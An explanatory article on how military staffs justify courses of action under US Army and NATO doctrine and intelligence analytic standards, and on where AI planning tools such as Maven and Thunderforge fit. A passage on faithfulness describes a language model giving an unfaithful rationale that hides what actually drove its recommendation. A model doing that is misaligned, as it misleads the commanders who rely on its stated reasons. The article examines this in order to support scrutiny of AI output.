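# Justification standards in military staff doctrine for AI-generated courses of action

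## How does a staff arrive at a recommendation, and what does AI now do in that work?

A military staff is the group of officers and enlisted specialists who help a commander plan and run operations. Each staff section handles one field, such as intelligence, logistics or fire support, and together the sections turn an order from a higher headquarters into a plan that subordinate units can carry out. They usually develop several courses of action (COAs), which are possible ways to accomplish the mission that specify who does what, when, where, how and why. The staff compares the COAs and recommends one, with reasons, and the commander decides. Doctrine, the published guidance that armed forces use for teaching and operations, sets out what such a recommendation must be based on. American and allied headquarters now have AI systems that can draft plans and write the reasons for them, so it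 matters whether those reasons can serve the purpose that doctrine assigns to a staff's reasons.

### Who decides and who recommends

Under ADP 5-0, the US Army's basic manual on operations, the commander drives planning and the staff supports it. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on a brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division, describe this division of work in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The commander frames the problem, defines the end state, selects the decisive operation (the action on which the mission depends) and accepts risk. The staff keeps its estimates current, fits the parts of the plan together, compares options and turns the commander's guidance into orders.

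NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), issued in June, divides the work in much the same way. The commander sets the criteria for choosing a COA before the staff develops any. The planning group then compares the COAs against those criteria using the commander's preferred method, such as free text, one-word grades, numerical scores or a rank order. After hearing the recommendation, the commander can accept a COA, change it, merge it with another or tell the staff to develop a new one. NATO expects the choice to draw on the commander's estimate, experience and judgement as well as the staff's advice, and it asks the commander to explain the decision, including the risks accepted.

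NATO requires the recommended COA and "the COA selection rationale", among other things, before the decision step begins. Even a good ranking of COAs would therefore fall short if it came without reasons.

### The seven steps

Army staffs plan by the military decision-making process (MDMP), which the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a handbook on large-scale combat, still describes as the primary planning process for division staffs. It has seven steps, and the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations* already listed them in 1997:

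1. Receipt of mission: an order arrives from the higher headquarters, and the staff works out how much time it has and sends subordinate units an early warning order.
2. Mission analysis: the staff establishes what the order requires, including tasks it only implies, together with the facts, limits and assumptions that bear on them.
3. COA development: the staff builds several distinct options and repairs or drops any that fail the viability tests, a set of pass-or-fail checks.
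4. COA analysis: the staff wargames each option, playing it through move by move against likely enemy actions.
5. COA comparison: the staff ranks the options against evaluation criteria, the measures it fixed before the comparison.
6. COA approval: the staff presents its recommendation in a decision briefing, and the commander chooses.
7. Orders production: the staff turns the chosen COA into an order that units can execute.

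Joint operations, which involve more than one service, use a similar process. A U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy lesson plan that draws on the 2011 joint planning manual also has students identify seven steps. NATO's seven steps are planning initiation, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis, COA validation and comparison, the commander's decision, and writing the plan. An officer trained in one sequence can follow the others without much trouble.

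All of them assume that the staff has time, but it often has little. NATO advises a headquarters to use no more than a third of the time available before its commander decides, leaving the rest for subordinate units, and the US Army has the same rule. A brigade staff with three days until an attack therefore gets at most one day. When a situation demands immediate action, NATO lets the commander direct the planners to develop only one COA, so the staff has nothing to compare it with. The US Army's 2026 handbook also reports that division staffs struggle to fill their planning cells, and *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) stresses that staffs need time and training to become good at the method. Much of AI's appeal to planners comes from this shortage of time and trained people.

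### One brigade's experience

The AI discussed here is mostly the large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. It can summarise a 200-page order, draft a new one or argue for a plan, and its prose will be fluent whether or not the content is right.

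The three captains describe how a staff used such tools during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for about twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added detail. Software transcribed the discussion, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the correct format. The captains consider this the most consequential use they found because the tactical idea remained the officers' own and the tool did the formatting.

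The brigade also used AI tools to pull tasks, constraints and deadlines out of the division's order, and it issued its warning order within an hour of receiving the division's. Other tools produced a working draft for mission analysis and kept timelines and matrices consistent as the plan changed. The brigade's executive officer had a model generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the fire plan if the main effort breached thirty minutes early. Over the exercise, the staff produced three complete orders, each in roughly 23 hours.

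The plans officer built courses of action by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer, and never asked the AI for them. The brigade also kept AI out of setting the commander's intent, choosing the decisive operation, authorising fires, accepting risk and signing orders. The captains consider this the correct doctrinal relationship between staff and AI, and want units to write it into their standing procedures.

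Even within those limits, the tools made significant mistakes without warning the staff. The staff found wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that units use to coordinate their advance), invented names for control measures that were not in the original order, and time-distance calculations that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains say that section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated.

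This account covers one exercise and comes from officers who took part in it. They report neither an error rate nor a comparison with a staff working without AI, and the claim that 23 hours is faster than most brigades is their own estimate. Their list of errors is probably more dependable, since they favour the tools and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. Every error on the list was one that a careful officer could find by checking the draft against the map or the original order. A bad reason for preferring one COA to another would be harder to catch that way.

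### What headquarters have in late 2026

The most widespread system is the Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as combining intelligence and other data, including satellite imagery, troop records, supply levels and objects that computer vision detects in drone video. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). From 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands that its instruction covers. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

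NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to a statement from the alliance's military headquarters, SHAPE, reprinted in the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) instead gives August, the month the reprint came out. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations, had access by the end of November.

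But access is a weak guide to use. Colonel Arnel David, the officer in charge of NATO's rollout, told Forces News that admirals and generals are keen but that a "frozen middle" of his own peers would rather stick with PowerPoint. In March the deputy commander of a NATO headquarters that was about to receive the system told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". SHAPE's statement describes only one use in a big 2026 exercise, which was to automate scripting and the opposing force's responses. That is work for the people who run an exercise, and it is quite different from recommending a COA to a commander. The published user counts don't show how many people use Maven to develop or compare COAs.

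Claims about results need similar care. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign in the Iran conflict. He was praising a programme within his own field, and his figure measures only the volume of strikes. It does not show whether the targets were well chosen or what justification anyone gave for them.

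GenAI.mil, a generative AI website that the Pentagon was rolling out in December 2025, is a more general tool. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, mentions it as a way to streamline processes across the whole organisation, and treats AI for commanders in the field as something the Army was still shaping. In the prototype the 4th Infantry Division was testing, models reviewed sensor data and nominated targets, and the commander decided whether to order a fire mission.

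Thunderforge comes closest to the staff's core work. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, awarded the project to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. According to public statements collected in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), the system is to draft plans and orders and carry out "automated wargaming of courses of action", first for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The paper also lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's language model that Scale AI adapted for uses that include generating COAs. Both descriptions reflect what the sponsors and makers intend. If the systems work as described, they will do much of steps three, four and seven, including the step that the brigade at Fort Polk reserved for people.

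### Two kinds of machine recommendation

Drinkall separates systems that sharpen a commander's picture of the battlefield from those that suggest what to do. He puts Maven in the second group and says it uses language models to make suggestions, but his own table of contracts marks Maven's use of language models as "inferred". NATO's version can run them, since SHAPE names models from Mistral and Meta, but it also hosts many other applications. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that more than 50 went into the NATO system during 2025. Someone who knows only that a recommendation "came from Maven" therefore knows very little about how it was reached.

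For the question of justification, what matters most is whether the recommendation came from an optimiser or from a language model. An optimiser searches through a large set of options and ranks them by a formula that people have written down. Suppose a convoy can take a fast route (six hours, with an expected loss of four vehicles) or a slow one (nine hours and one vehicle), and the program looks for the lowest value of

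cost = hours + *w* × vehicles lost

where *w* is the number of hours that one vehicle is worth. With *w* = 2 the fast route costs 14 and the slow one 11, so the program recommends the slow route. With *w* = 0.5 the costs are 8 and 9.5, and it recommends the fast one. The order flips at *w* = 1.

A staff can question every part of this. The loss estimates may be poor, or the formula may leave out something the commander cares about, such as surprise. The value of *w* is really a judgement about acceptable risk, which belongs to the commander and which a programmer may have settled months earlier without noticing. But nobody has to wonder why the program preferred the slow route. The formula is the reason, and an officer can change *w*, run it again and watch the answer move. (This gets harder when the scoring formula is itself a neural network that learned from data, as in some newer systems.)

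A language model recommends the slow route in prose, perhaps citing the threat of ambush and the need to preserve vehicles for the next phase. It may give such reasons before its answer, in a series of reasoning steps called a chain of thought. It may also give them after the answer, in an explanation called a post-hoc rationale, for instance when an officer asks why. Both look like the reasons a staff officer would give, and both may contain good military arguments.

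Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the answer. An explanation can sound right without being faithful. Suppose the planning file contains a stray remark that the commander likes the slow route, and the model would have recommended the fast one without it. If the model's explanation mentions only ambushes and vehicles, it is unfaithful, even if every sentence about ambushes is true. The officer reading it has no formula to inspect and no *w* to change. He can rerun the model with the remark deleted, but only if he suspects that the remark mattered.

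Real systems can combine the two kinds. The Defense Innovation Unit describes Thunderforge as using language models together with simulations and wargaming by software agents. In such a system, a simulation could score the COAs and a language model could then write the paragraph recommending the highest-scoring one. The language model would be explaining a result from another program, so an officer who wanted the actual basis for the recommendation would have to examine the simulation's inputs and scores.

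## What must a staff show a commander before a decision?

An officer who recommends a course of action must show the commander that it would work and that the staff compared it fairly with real alternatives. The officer must also show the facts and assumptions it rests on, and its risks. A plausible reason is not enough, whether the idea came from the officer or a language model. The most recent full statement of this standard is NATO's June 2026 planning doctrine, AJP-5, Edition B, which supersedes Edition A, Version 2.

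Most of the demands in AJP-5 use the word "should". NATO calls its planning policy prescriptive and its doctrine descriptive, and offers AJP-5 mainly as guidance. A staff that skips a step falls short of a professional standard but hasn't necessarily broken a rule.

The American standard is harder to identify because the Army has reorganised its manuals. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (FM 6-0, 2014) covers the decision matrix, the decision briefing and the written formats line by line. It is no longer in force but remains a good guide to what each product contains. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0, 2022) took over its chapters on problem solving, running estimates and the MDMP, and a 2022 edition of FM 6-0, under the same title, replaced the rest. An unofficial web guide, *7 Critical Steps*, describes a November 2024 edition of FM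 5-0, so an officer citing Army doctrine should first check which edition is current.

### Facts and planning assumptions

During mission analysis, NATO planners fill in a three-column table. The first column holds a factor, meaning information "known to be true" that matters to the operation. The second holds a deduction about why the factor matters, and the third holds a conclusion about what the staff should do or study next. In NATO's example, the factor is that the seaports can handle only limited traffic, and the deduction is that large, heavy forces could not deploy through them quickly. The planners conclude that they should send enabling forces ahead to expand the ports, agree on port use with the host nation and keep alternatives ready. A commander who doubts one of these conclusions can follow the row back and ask whether the ports' capacity is really that limited.

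The staff fills gaps in the facts with planning assumptions, which it treats as true without proof. NATO counts an assumption as valid only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. Suppose nobody knows whether a bridge on the slow route will bear loaded trucks. The staff can reasonably assume the bridge will hold if similar trucks crossed it last month and nobody can inspect it before the plan is due. If engineers can reach the bridge this afternoon, the assumption isn't necessary and the staff should send them.

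NATO also forbids assuming away a critical problem, for instance by ignoring an enemy capability or expecting unrealistic success from friendly forces. The assumption "The enemy will not ambush the fast route" breaks this rule because the ambush is the main problem the plan has to deal with.

Even a valid assumption may create risk. The planners check it against the risks they already identified and add a new risk if none fits. If the assumption proves false, they need a branch, which is an alternative plan for the changed situation. For the bridge, the branch might be the fast route with a heavier escort.

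In 2014, the U.S. Army required a formal staff study to attribute each fact to a source unless the fact was generally accepted. The study also had to include every relevant fact, so that the commander could consider those that did not support the recommendation.

### The five viability tests

NATO planners first sketch tentative COAs in broad terms and then put five questions to each of them:

- Feasibility: can the force carry out the COA with the time, room and means it will probably have, in the conditions it will face?
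- Acceptability: are the likely achievements worth the expected costs, including casualties, resources, collateral effects and media reaction?
- Completeness and compliance: does the COA answer who, what, when, where, why and, to a limited extent, how, and does it apply allied doctrine appropriately?
- Exclusivity: does the COA differ enough from the others to make its comparative advantages and disadvantages clear?
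- Suitability: does the COA accomplish the mission and comply with the planning guidance?

A course of action has to pass all five tests. If it fails one, the staff either adjusts it until it passes or rejects it and keeps it out of the commander's briefing. Strength on one test can't make up for failure on another, so a clever plan that would run out of fuel halfway still fails.

The tests need different kinds of evidence. For the convoy, feasibility depends largely on distances, speeds, fuel and the number of working trucks. Acceptability is a judgement about whether saving three hours is worth losing three more vehicles. Exclusivity concerns the whole set of COAs, since two slow-route plans that differ only in their refuelling stop could each be sound but would give the commander no real choice.

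A staff could still steer the decision by pairing its favourite with an option that passes every test but is plainly worse. In NATO's process, the commander has an early chance to prevent this, because the planners brief the tentative COAs before developing any in detail. The commander can then rule some out, add others or change parts of them. For each COA that passed the tests, the planners also judge the likelihood and impact of the risks from mission analysis in every phase. They couldn't do this earlier, because likelihood and impact depend on which plan the force carries out.

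American staffs apply almost the same tests under different names.

| NATO, 2026 | U.S. Army, 2014 (superseded) |
|---|---|
| Viability tests | Screening criteria |
| Feasibility, acceptability, suitability | Feasible, acceptable, suitable |
| Exclusivity | Distinguishable |
| Completeness and compliance | Complete |
| Commander's COA selection criteria | Evaluation criteria |
| COA validation and comparison | COA comparison |

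A U.S. Army staff study had to list the COAs that the staff had screened out and name the criterion that each had failed, whereas under NATO's rule a commander may never hear of the rejected COAs. The Army considered this information especially important when the commander had wanted the staff to consider one of the rejected COAs.

### Wargaming

If time permits, the staff then wargames each COA. NATO divides the game into cycles in which the friendly side acts, the enemy reacts and the friendly side responds. Play then stops while subject experts and a referee assess the probable result, which becomes the starting point for the next cycle. In a game of the slow route, the convoy might set off, the enemy might mine the approach to the bridge, and engineers might clear it in two hours. The staff would learn that the journey could take eleven hours instead of nine and that the engineers should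 travel near the front.

Ideally, the staff wargames each friendly COA against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy COA, so two friendly COAs require four games. Team scribes record corrections to the plan, extra forces it needs, casualty estimates, new risks and the points at which the commander will have to make a decision. The staff can play the operation by phase, by area, or around the decisive conditions it must achieve. NATO warns that each method can lead the staff to miss things. For example, playing by phase can draw them into tactical discussions, and playing around decisive conditions can lead them to neglect the most likely or most dangerous enemy COA.

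According to NATO, wargame results "do not validate or invalidate a COA", and the staff should treat them as data points that highlight risks and opportunities. This is sensible because a game is a single run based on people's judgements about an enemy who may act differently. Mathematical models don't remove this difficulty. NATO notes that they simplify reality and that the trends they show are only as good as the figures people put in. An officer can therefore report that the convoy lost two hours at the bridge in the game, but can't justify a COA by saying that it won the wargame.

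The U.S. Army seemed to take a different view in 2014, when it told players to keep checking feasibility, acceptability and suitability during the game and to reject any course of action that failed. The two views are compatible if one separates the outcome of a game from what the staff learns while playing it. Suppose the engineer officer looks up the bridge's load limit during play and finds that it is too low for the trucks. The slow route then fails the feasibility test, regardless of which side is winning.

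The Army also had rules for the players' conduct. The intelligence officer had to play the enemy realistically and try to win, while the chief of staff or executive officer acted as an unbiased controller. Players had to set aside their sense of "what the commander wants" and avoid defending a COA just because they had developed it. They were not to reach a conclusion early and then gather facts to support it, and they had to wait until the next step to compare COAs.

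A commander can't tell from the finished product whether the staff followed these rules. A table of advantages and disadvantages may look the same whether the staff found them during the game or had already chosen a course of action. The Army partly addressed this by having staff members write down the rationale for each action during the game and use those notes later in the comparison.

### Comparing COAs by the commander's criteria

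A NATO commander's selection criteria should reflect what the commander considers most important, given the higher commander's directive and the design of the operation. The commander may revise the criteria after seeing the tentative COAs, and NATO calls it critical that the planners review the criteria at that point. When comparing COAs, the staff should apply the same criteria with the same weights to each one. Otherwise, it could judge a slow route on losses and a fast route on speed, and rate both as excellent.

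American practice gives the staff a larger role. In its 2014 manual, the U.S. Army had the staff develop evaluation criteria during mission analysis for the commander to approve. A staff study had to define each criterion by a short title, a definition, a unit of measure, a benchmark and a formula. For the convoy, one criterion might be "losses", defined as vehicles that fail to arrive and measured by number of vehicles, with a benchmark of two and the formula "fewer is better". With that much detail, two officers who rate the same COA separately should get the same answer, or at least be able to find out why they didn't.

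The evaluation criteria should also connect to the rest of the analysis. The U.S. Army's *MDMP & Risk*, an article for planners, treats the criteria as the initial risk estimate in another format and recommends that the same people write both together. On that view, the staff should explain any criterion that matches no known risk.

NATO asks planners to score the COAs against the criteria, compare their advantages and disadvantages, rate how well each one performed against the enemy's COAs in the wargame, and update the risk assessment. The planners then recommend the COA with the highest probability of success that stays within acceptable costs and the commander's attitude to risk. The COA with the best score may therefore not be the right one to recommend, because another may be more likely to succeed within those limits.

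### The decision matrix

A common tool for comparison is the decision matrix. The staff ranks the COAs on each criterion, with 1 for the best, and multiplies each rank by the weight of the criterion. It then adds up the results for each COA, and the lowest total wins. With two criteria the formula is

total = *w*₁ × *r*₁ + *w*₂ × *r*₂

where each *r* is a rank and each *w* is a weight.

Suppose the commander cares more about losses than about speed. COA A, the slow route, ranks first for low losses and second for speed. COA B, the fast route, has the reverse ranking.

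| | Losses (rank) | Speed (rank) | Total, equal weights | Total, losses doubled | Total, speed doubled by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| COA B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

With equal weights the COAs tie. Doubling the weight on losses gives A 2 × 1 + 2 = 4 and B 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the staff recommends A, which has the lower total and matches the commander's priority. If an officer doubles the weight on speed by mistake, A gets 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and B gets 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and the staff recommends B. A's total minus B's is *w*₂ − *w*₁, so the staff recommends A whenever losses have the larger weight.

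When low ranks are good, the most important criterion should still get the largest weight. It can seem natural to give it a low weight instead, since low numbers are better elsewhere in the matrix. Schropfer (2016), an Army captain writing in *Army Chemical Review*, explains that a weight multiplies the penalty for not being best. Coming second instead of first adds one point on an ordinary criterion and two points on a criterion with double the weight.

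In April 2016 the Army issued Change 2 to the 2014 manual, partly to correct what the covering sheet calls "errors in how to weight evaluation criteria". The revised sample matrix includes a note that more important criteria get higher weights. Checking the addition would not expose the error in the convoy example, because every column adds up correctly. To find it, someone has to compare the weights with what the commander said.

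Weights can also be too large. Schropfer gives an example with four criteria weighted 6, 3, 2 and 1. One COA is better on the most important criterion, and the other is better on the remaining three. Both total 18, and the staff breaks the tie in favour of the COA that leads on the top criterion. If the top weight drops to 5, the other COA wins 17 to 16. He therefore advises keeping the largest weight at least one below the sum of the others.

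This rule works for two COAs. With three or more, ranks can differ by more than one place, and the lesser criteria may still decide the result. The convoy matrix has only two criteria, so any unequal weighting breaks the rule. Once the staff doubles the weight on losses, speed can no longer affect the result. The staff would do better to tell the commander that losses decided the result than to present the totals as a balance of two considerations.

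Ranking also discards the size of a difference. The fast route ranks second on losses whether the force would lose four vehicles or forty. The formula an optimiser minimises avoids this problem because it uses the actual hours and vehicles. NATO also allows numerical ratings instead of ranks.

A change in one staff judgement can reverse the result of a decision matrix. The U.S. Army's sample matrix compares two COAs on simplicity, manoeuvre, fires, civil control and mass, with double weight on manoeuvre and mass. The lower score is better, so COA 2 wins by 10 to 11. If the staff reversed its view of which COA was simpler, COA 1 would win by the same margin.

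Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison*, a training slide, presents simple ranking as a way to minimise "perceptual bias and intuitive insight". Adding up the ranks introduces no bias, but people supply the ranks and the weights, and the U.S. Army said both could be "highly subjective". It advised that comparing courses of action (COAs) one criterion at a time was probably more useful than comparing totals, and it left the commander free to choose a COA that did not come out best in the matrix.

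### The decision briefing

The staff normally presents all this in a decision briefing. The U.S. Army's 2014 format for a commander who did not already know the problem ran in this order:

1. The briefer greets the commander, gives a name and organisation, and announces a decision briefing and its security classification.
2. The briefer states the problem.
3. The recommendation follows at once, before any of the evidence.
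4. The facts come next, both positive and negative.
5. The briefer identifies the assumptions that the staff needed to bridge gaps in the facts.
6. The briefer discusses the various options that could solve the problem.
7. The analysis lists the screening and evaluation criteria and discusses the advantages and disadvantages of each COA.
8. The comparison shows how the COAs measure up against each other.
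9. The conclusion explains why the recommended solution is best.
10. The briefer takes questions, recaps the main ideas and restates the recommendation.
11. If the commander has not yet decided, the briefer asks directly for a decision.

The Army required conclusions and recommendations to "flow logically from facts and assumptions". It also wanted the recommendation worded precisely enough to become the decision statement. "Favour the slow route where practicable" would be too vague, because a commander who approved it would not have decided which route the convoy would take.

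When the decision concerned a COA, the staff also presented the intent of the next two commanders up the chain, the state of the force, and current intelligence on the enemy and terrain. For each COA, they gave the assumptions, the results of the staff sections' running estimates, the risks, and a summary of the wargame, including any resulting changes to the plan. NATO likewise expects an update on the operating environment and the assumptions behind the COAs. It wants this kept brief but detailed enough for the commander to see the main issues, and it allows the staff to submit the recommendation in writing.

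A commander who knew the problem well could get a shorter briefing that covered only the problem, essential background, impacts and recommended solution. But the U.S. Army still required the briefer to be ready with the facts, assumptions, alternatives and reasons. A briefer who has only the text on the slide can't meet that requirement, whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

If the staff could not agree on a course of action, the chief of staff or executive officer chose which one to recommend. The staff was still supposed to tell the commander about any significant disagreement and discuss it if necessary. After the briefing, the briefer wrote a memorandum recording what was presented, the recommendation, the commander's decision and any instructions.

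### Staff studies and decision papers

For some problems the commander needs a formal written report, which the U.S. Army called a staff study. Its body had to explain the recommendation and its basis clearly enough that the commander could understand them without opening the enclosures. The format began with the problem, recommendation and background, then listed the facts, assumptions, possible solutions and criteria. Analysis, comparison and conclusion came next, followed by a record of coordination with other offices and a block where the commander could approve or disapprove.

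The format made the argument easier to check in several ways. The author had to support each criterion with a listed fact or assumption, explain the weights, and reach a conclusion that matched the recommendation at the top. The Army also listed common faults for leaders to look for, such as facts that first appear in the discussion and criteria that first appear in the analysis or comparison. A leader who looked for new criteria would catch a staff that had added one to favour its preferred COA after seeing that COA losing.

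A staff study kept a more lasting record of disagreement than a briefing did. Each reviewing office marked whether it concurred, concurred with comment or did not concur, and a representative initialled the entry and gave a name and position. An office that objected wrote a statement of nonconcurrence, which the U.S. Army defined as a recommendation to reject all or part of the study. The statement had to address specific points, explain why they were wrong or unacceptable and, when possible, offer an alternative.

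If discussion could not resolve an objection, the study's author could either change the study, provided the analysis and comparison supported the change, or write a "consideration of nonconcurrence". A change to the final draft meant circulating it again. A consideration of nonconcurrence had to present the objection accurately, assess it objectively and explain why the commander should reject it. The commander then received the written objection and the consideration with the study. For example, if the logistics officer thought the slow route would use too much fuel, the commander would read that objection in the officer's own words.

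A decision paper was a shorter document for cases that did not need a formal report. It was at most two pages long, excluding the coordination list and supporting documents, and covered the decision required, the recommendation, the background and the likely impacts. The same coordination rules applied. Unlike a staff study, it was not self-contained, and much of the supporting material stayed in the responsible officer's file. The commander could ask for that file, so it had to contain the reasoning left out of the paper.

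### The commander's own reasons

NATO expects commanders to base the decision on their own analysis, which led to the selection criteria, as well as on the staff's recommendation and rationale.

The commander's reasons may therefore differ from the staff's, so it matters that NATO asks the commander to explain the choice and the risks accepted. Suppose the staff recommends the slow route to save vehicles, but the commander picks the fast one, knowing that the unit at the far end will run out of ammunition in seven hours. Without the commander's explanation, subordinates who had read only the staff's rationale would misjudge what matters most in the plan.

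A commander may also alter a COA or merge two of them, which produces a plan that the staff has not examined as a whole. NATO then has the staff refine the chosen COA and apply a final acceptability check. The U.S. Army's 2014 manual required more of the staff, who had to wargame any COA that the commander modified or introduced and present the results with a recommendation.

The U.S. Army also had commanders state in their final planning guidance how much risk they were willing to accept. They needed the higher commander's approval for any risk that might endanger that commander's mission. If losing four vehicles on the fast route could leave the division without fuel for its own attack, the brigade commander could not accept that risk alone.

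## What standards apply to the evidence behind a recommendation?

In the convoy example, the convoy loses four vehicles on the fast route only if the enemy ambushes it roughly as the staff expects, so the comparison of routes depends on a judgement about the enemy. Planning doctrine sets fairly loose standards for such judgements. It mainly requires true facts and, in a formal staff study, their sources. Intelligence analysts must also describe how good the source is, how sure they are, and what else could explain the same reports.

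### The US analytic standards

The main American rulebook is *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the CIA and the other agencies and departmental offices that make up the Intelligence Community. McMahon (2024) traces the directive to a law that drew on the official inquiries into the September 11 attacks and into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The 2015 directive is still current, with later amendments that gave more independence to the office that hears analysts' complaints and required annual training in the standards.

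Every analytic product "shall" be objective, timely, free of political influence and informed by all available sources. It must also follow nine tradecraft standards. Most of the detail in those standards uses the word "should", as NATO's planning doctrine does. But each agency has to review its products against the standards and report to ODNI every year, so there is a real risk that an analyst who ignores them will be found out.

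Suppose a brigade is defending a river line and its intelligence officers must judge whether the enemy will attack in the north or the south. A local driver says he saw bridging equipment on the northern road at dawn.

Under the standard on source quality, analysts identify the sources and methods behind their judgement and describe anything that affects the sources' value, such as age, access, motive or possible deception. ODNI also encourages a short statement on the whole source base. If three reports of movement in the north all came from the same driver, analysts should tell the commander in that statement.

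The standard on uncertainty covers likelihood and confidence, which have their own rules (below). Analysts should also explain what causes the uncertainty and name indicators, which are observations that would raise or lower it.

Analysts then have to distinguish between information, assumptions and judgements. The driver's sighting is information. "The enemy has only one set of bridging equipment" is an assumption, and "the enemy will probably cross in the north" is a judgement that depends on both. When an assumption is central to the argument or fills an important gap, analysts should state it and explain how the judgement would change if it were wrong. Planners, by contrast, have to show that a planning assumption is necessary.

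The fourth standard is analysis of alternatives. For example, the bridging equipment might be part of a feint, or the enemy might need it to repair a supply route. ODNI considers such analysis especially important when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have severe consequences. Language models can list alternatives in seconds, but *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that they create many "convincing-but-wrong" hypotheses. A long list therefore proves little, and analysts still have to work out what each alternative assumes, how likely it is and what it would mean for the brigade.

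Relevance means addressing the implications for the reader, which here might be how much time the brigade would have to move its reserve. One criticism, published in The Cipher Brief, is that this standard is listed fifth of nine, on the sixth page of an eight-page document, so analysts could think it is a minor concern.

The standard on argument requires analysts to put the main message first, as the Army's decision briefing did, and to acknowledge significant evidence against their judgement. A paragraph that mentioned the northern sighting but left out a report of enemy engineers in the south would not meet the standard, even if it were well written.

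Analysts should also tell readers whether a major judgement has changed since the last product, and which new information or reasoning changed it. This is difficult for a language model, which has no record of the previous assessment unless somebody supplies it. Its answer can also change because of a new prompt or model version, without any new information about the enemy.

On accuracy, ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Analysts should state the likelihood, timing and nature of the event precisely enough for someone to check the judgement later. An analyst who writes "The enemy may attack in the north" cannot be proved wrong, whether or not the attack comes.

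The last standard is that analysts should use visuals where a map or chart conveys something better than text. The other standards still apply to visuals. For example, an analyst who draws a thick red arrow pointing at the northern crossing can easily leave out the "probably" that was in the text.

### Likelihood and confidence

For likelihood, ODNI requires analysts to use one of two sets of terms, each tied to the same percentages:

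| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly discourages mixing the sets of probability terms, since a reader might think that "likely" and "probable" mean different things. A product that does mix them must include a disclaimer. The scale has no term for 0% or 100%.

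The bands are wide enough to matter to a plan. Suppose the enemy will attack in either the north or the south, and the brigade can place its reserve in only one of them. Let *p* be the probability of a northern attack. An attack in the north without the reserve there would cost the brigade 1 unit of damage, and an attack in the south without the reserve there would cost 2. Placing the reserve in the south then has an expected cost of *p*, and placing it in the north has an expected cost of 2(1 − *p*). The north is the better place only if

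*p* > 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3.

"Probably" covers 55 to 80 per cent, a range that extends both below and above the threshold for sending the reserve north. At 60 per cent, the reserve should go south, even though the attack will probably come in the north. A commander facing this choice would need to ask the analysts for a narrower range.

Confidence in a judgement is separate from the likelihood of the event. It describes how solid the basis for the judgement is, including the amount and quality of the reporting, the logic and the analysts' knowledge of the subject. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50 per cent. An analyst with one report can judge an attack very likely but have low confidence in that judgement.

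ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the enemy will probably attack in the north" could lead a reader to combine the two and conclude that an attack is almost certain. The distinction also affects what the commander does next. If confidence is low, another drone flight may be worth the delay, but if confidence is high and the likelihood is still only 60 per cent, more reporting may not help much and the plan has to work whether or not the enemy attacks in the north.

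A language model will produce a percentage or a confidence level whenever asked, but only testing can show whether those figures are accurate.

### Grading a single report

Armies also use a much older and shorter code for individual reports. A letter grades the reliability of the source and a number grades the credibility of the information. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces NATO's 2003 definitions for the letters, and *Admiralty Scale*, a reference file for software, lists both halves:

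| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The US Army's version, from its field manual on human intelligence, is nearly identical. As reproduced in Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability*, it defines a B source as one that has a history of mostly valid information and raises only minor doubts. An F means that there is not enough information to judge the source, so it is not the lowest rating. The distinction between C and D is rather vague, because both describe a source that has provided valid information in the past and they differ only in whether the doubts are "significant".

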